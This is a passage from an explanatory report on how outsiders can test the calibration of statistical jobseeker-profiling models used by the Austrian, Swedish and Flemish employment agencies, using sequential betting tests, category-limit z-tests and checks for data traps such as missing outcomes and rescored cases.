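Logistic recalibration is less demanding because it uses everyone's outcome. But it assumes that errors change smoothly across the scale, so it may miss an error that occurs only near the threshold.

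### Watching a model month by month

A regulator may want to retest a model each month as new outcomes arrive. Repeating an ordinary test this way produces too many false alarms. If an analyst tests the accumulated data ten times at the 5% level, a perfectly calibrated model has about a 19% chance of failing at least once.

Tests based on betting avoid this. Say the analyst suspects that people with a score of 0.47 really have a 42% chance of finding work. The analyst starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and goes through these people one by one. If the next person finds work, the analyst multiplies the money by 0.42/0.47 = 0.89. If not, the analyst multiplies it by 0.58/0.53 = 1.09. If the score is right, the money stays the same on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often the analyst looks. If the true rate is 42%, the money reaches 20 units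 after about 600 people on average.

The analyst can revise the suspected rate during the test, as long as nobody's outcome influences the bet on that person. Sebastian Arnold, Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel published calibration tests of this kind in 2023. In the same year, Ben Chugg and colleagues used betting to check deployed systems for differences between groups. Their method still works if the auditor is more likely to see some people than others, provided the auditor knows those probabilities.

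The bets can't be settled until the outcomes are known. If the model predicts whether someone will find work within six months, it will have been making mistakes for at least six months before the bettor's money starts to grow.

### When only the category is available

Many agencies store or release only the category that a person's predicted probability falls into. If the model is calibrated, the success rate in each category must lie between the category's limits, apart from sampling error. For example, if everyone in a category has a predicted probability above 0.66, their average prediction is also above 0.66, so their success rate should be too.

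In an invented case, 400 people are in a category for those with a chance above 66%, and 244 of them (61%) find work. The category's lower limit is L = 0.66, and

z = (0.61 − L) / √(L(1 − L)/400) = −0.05/0.0237 = −2.1

If everyone's true chance were exactly 66%, a result this low would occur less than 2% of the time, and even less often if some people's chances were higher. So the model probably overestimates this group's chances. If the agency also disclosed that the group's average score was 0.78, the evidence would be overwhelming, with a z of about −8.

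If 75% had found work, the result would be consistent with good calibration, because scores between 0.66 and 1 can average 0.75. But it would be weak evidence of good calibration, because the actual average score could have been 0.90, which is 15 percentage points too high, or 0.68, which is 7 points too low. Even if the average were exactly 0.75, scores that were too high for some jobseekers could offset scores that were too low for others, as in the table of 400 jobseekers.

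Categories that cover a narrow range of scores give a stronger test of calibration. The Flemish medium group covers scores from 35% to 50%, so even a modest error could push its success rate outside that range. An outsider would first have to exclude people whom VDAB put in the group for reasons other than their score. For most newly registered jobseekers in Sweden in 2022, Independent Search covered every score from 0.2 to 1, so almost any model would pass. Intensive Support covered only scores below 0.2, so a success rate of 30% without support would be strong evidence of an error.

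The outcome used to check calibration must match the model's definition of success. AMS's short-term model predicts whether someone will work at least 90 days within seven months. An outsider who counts any job in that period, however brief, will find too many successes and may miss real overprediction. Someone who counts only people who reach 90 days within six months will find too few, and could wrongly conclude that a well-calibrated model overpredicts.

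### Traps in the data

In the invented category above, 156 people had no recorded job. If 16 of them had a job that the register missed, the success rate would rise to 65% and z would shrink to −0.4. Payroll records are therefore much better evidence than a register with gaps like those in Sweden's.

Pooled requests can be biased in a different way, because people who are still unemployed may be more willing to take part. Suppose 1,000 people each have a score of 0.47, and 470 of them find work. If 10% of those 470 take part and 20% of the other 530 do, the pool contains 47 people who found work and 106 who didn't. The success rate in the pool is 31%, so a well-calibrated model appears to overestimate by 16 points. Organisers can reduce this bias by recruiting people soon after the decision, before anyone knows the outcome, and following up everyone who joined.

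The follow-up period can distort the result even in official data. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had dropped people from its COMPAS data if they had been observed for less than two years and had not reoffended, but had kept some with equally short follow-up who had. This raised the apparent reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. The Swedish agency once made a similar mistake. *Utvecklade matchningstjänster* (Rödin, 2023), its April report to the government, explains that an earlier measure overstated the results of the agency's matching service because it counted participants who had left for a job or a course, but not those who were still in the service without one.

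Scores also change over time. In Rambjer's data, the score at a caseworker's first profiling differed from the score at registration by between −0.76 and +0.80, though most changes were small. An outsider should use the score behind the decision and count the follow-up period from the date of that score. Using the latest score on file can make well-calibrated scores look badly calibrated. If 40 of 100 people with a score of 0.40 find work and the agency later rescores the other 60 at 0.20, the file will show that everyone at 0.40 found work and nobody at 0.20 did.

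Thresholds and models change too. Eriksson, Pousette Lilljeqvist and Rödin count six sets of entry rules for the Swedish matching service between 2020 and 2023, including one that the agency adjusted after correcting an error in the tool, in their October 2023 follow-up report, *Utvecklade matchningstjänster*. Recalibration is automated in Flanders, according to *Algorithm Profiling in Public Employment Services (PES)*, so a year of data may cover several versions of the model, and each version needs its own test.

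Checking many small groups is likely to produce false alarms. Testing ten groups in ten score ranges makes 100 tests, of which about five will fail at the 5% level even if the model is perfectly calibrated. It is best to choose one main test before seeing the data, such as the calibration error for people over 50 with predicted probabilities between 0.45 and 0.50, and to treat any other failures as leads to check in new data.

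The formulas above also assume that people's outcomes are independent. When a factory closes, hundreds of people compete for the same few jobs, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formulas give. An analyst can allow for this with a bootstrap that resamples whole towns instead of individuals.

### What the Austrian figures show

The developers of the AMS system published the share of correct predictions for nine selected populations. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* reports values of 80–84% for group A and 81–91% for group C. Both groups pass the category test, since 80–84% of people in group A found the required work, which is above the 66% limit, and 9–19% of people in group C did, which is below the 25% limit.

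This is only weak evidence of calibration. If the average score in group A was 0.82, the model was about right on average, but if it was 0.92, the model's scores were about ten points too high on average. AMS could show which is true by releasing the average score for each group.

A model can also be right about most of the people it puts in a group and still miss many who belong there. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* illustrates this with a population in which 30% belong in group A. If the model puts 30 out of 100 people in the group and 24 of them belong there, 80% of its placements are correct and it misses six people. If it puts only ten there and eight of them belong, 80% are still correct, but it misses 22.

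The developers gave no figures for group B, but an outsider could test that group against both limits. Fewer than 66% of its members should have met the short-term definition of success, and more than 25% should have met the long-term one. The developers also gave no figures for people with a "migration background" at the start of their unemployment.

It also helps to ask whether the people used to test the model were in its training data. An ordinary logistic regression always has an observed-to-expected ratio of exactly 1 on its own training data, so a good ratio there is no evidence that the model will work on new people. According to *Algorithm Profiling in Public Employment Services (PES)*, few agencies explain their accuracy figures in enough detail to rule out this overlap.

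The only independent result points weakly the other way. In Achterhold and colleagues' reconstruction of the model for young adults, about half of the roughly 20 test cases in group A found the required work. That is below the 66% limit, but with a z of about −1.5 the shortfall could be chance, and the reconstruction may itself contain an error. The published figures are compatible with either a well-calibrated Austrian model or a fairly badly calibrated one.

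### What the Swedish figures show

Sweden has published more. Its matching service had three levels, from A for the highest predicted chances to C for the lowest. The table shows Rödin's figures for the share of participants who went on to at least four months of work or study.

| Joined the service | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to early December 2020 | 36% | 32% | 32% |
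| December 2020 to July 2021 | 44% | 40% | 34% |
| August to mid-November 2021 | 30% | 26% | 24% |

The levels are mostly in the right order, so the tool could distinguish between jobseekers to some extent. But the percentages can't show whether the scores were right, because the participants had all received support and could start a job or course up to 14 months after joining, whereas the score predicted work within six months. The success rate also depends heavily on what counts as success. In Eriksson and colleagues' larger sample, 33% of participants succeeded. Work accounted for 83% of these successes, and about a third of the jobs were subsidised, so about 27% of participants found work and 18% found unsubsidised work.

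The tool rated everyone in level A as having better chances than anyone in level C. But participants in level A who had been unemployed for over two years did no better than participants in level C who had been unemployed for less than a year. Both groups had a success rate of 35% in the first period and 37% in the second. In the third, the long-term unemployed in level A did worse, at 25% compared with 30%.

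It is more likely that the agency had not adjusted its limits enough for length of unemployment, which the model left out, than that people in level C got more help. Extra help is unlikely because Eriksson and colleagues found little difference between levels in the typical amount of support, which they put at six hours a month, although the companies were paid more for people in level C. Wrong data is another possibility. Rödin reports that the agency had discovered that such data had given some jobseekers the wrong predicted chance and put some of them in the wrong level, but it did not yet know how many.

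The reports also contain an admission that the tool could not take the weaker labour market into account during the pandemic. Most jobseekers' chances of finding work fell, but its predictions stayed the same. The agency compensated by letting more people with high predicted chances into the service.

By 2022 the error may have run in the opposite direction, with scores that were too low. One of Rambjer's tables gives an average score of 0.50, and an estimated 55.6% of the same jobseekers would have found full-time work within six months without support. If 0.50 is the average of the original scores and not of an adjusted version that Rambjer also used, the observed-to-expected ratio is at least 1.11. The true ratio would be higher because the score was also meant to cover part-time work, which the 55.6% excludes. With more than 130,000 decisions, chance is not a plausible explanation for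 the gap.

For people recommended for support, the category test nearly settles whether the model is calibrated. If about 45% of them would have found full-time work without support, as Rambjer's figures imply, a calibrated model would give them an average score of about 0.45. Because 44% of them scored below 0.2, the other 56% would need to average at least 0.64, even though each of them scored below the threshold for their length of unemployment. The agency could show whether that is possible by releasing this group's average score.

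All of these results concern the model that Sweden replaced in April 2023. The new model includes length of unemployment, and Eriksson and colleagues wrote that this would let the agency compare results by predicted chance within each level in later reports. An outsider could start by asking for that comparison.

### Finding the cause

Scores and outcomes can show that a model is wrong, but not why. If the Swedish scores were too low in 2022, the cause might have been the jobs missing from the training data, a stronger labour market or faulty inputs, each of which needs a different remedy.

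The COMPAS data led to the same difficulty. ProPublica's analysis suggested that race was related to the score even after accounting for age, sex and criminal history. Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker replied in 2020 that this finding depended on an assumption about how COMPAS used age, and that the assumption was probably wrong. Nobody could settle the matter from outside because the formula was still secret.

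Some outsiders can submit invented cases to a model and change one input at a time to learn how a health problem or a different postcode affects the score. These queries can't test calibration, because invented cases have no employment outcomes to compare with the predictions. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit of an AI system, and that auditors also need to see its inner workings, its documentation and how its developers built it.

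How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim. Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur (2024) treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor states a claim and then asks what evidence could refute it. A table of outcomes can refute the claim that people with a score of 0.47 have a 47% chance of finding work. Checking whether the agency entered a jobseeker's data correctly requires the jobseeker's file, and checking that the model does not use country of birth requires the list of inputs.

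It makes sense to start with the outcomes because they are easy to request and reveal no trade secrets. If they show that scores for people over 50 are ten points too high, a regulator has a specific reason to demand the training data, and the agency can begin recalibrating before anyone has found the cause.
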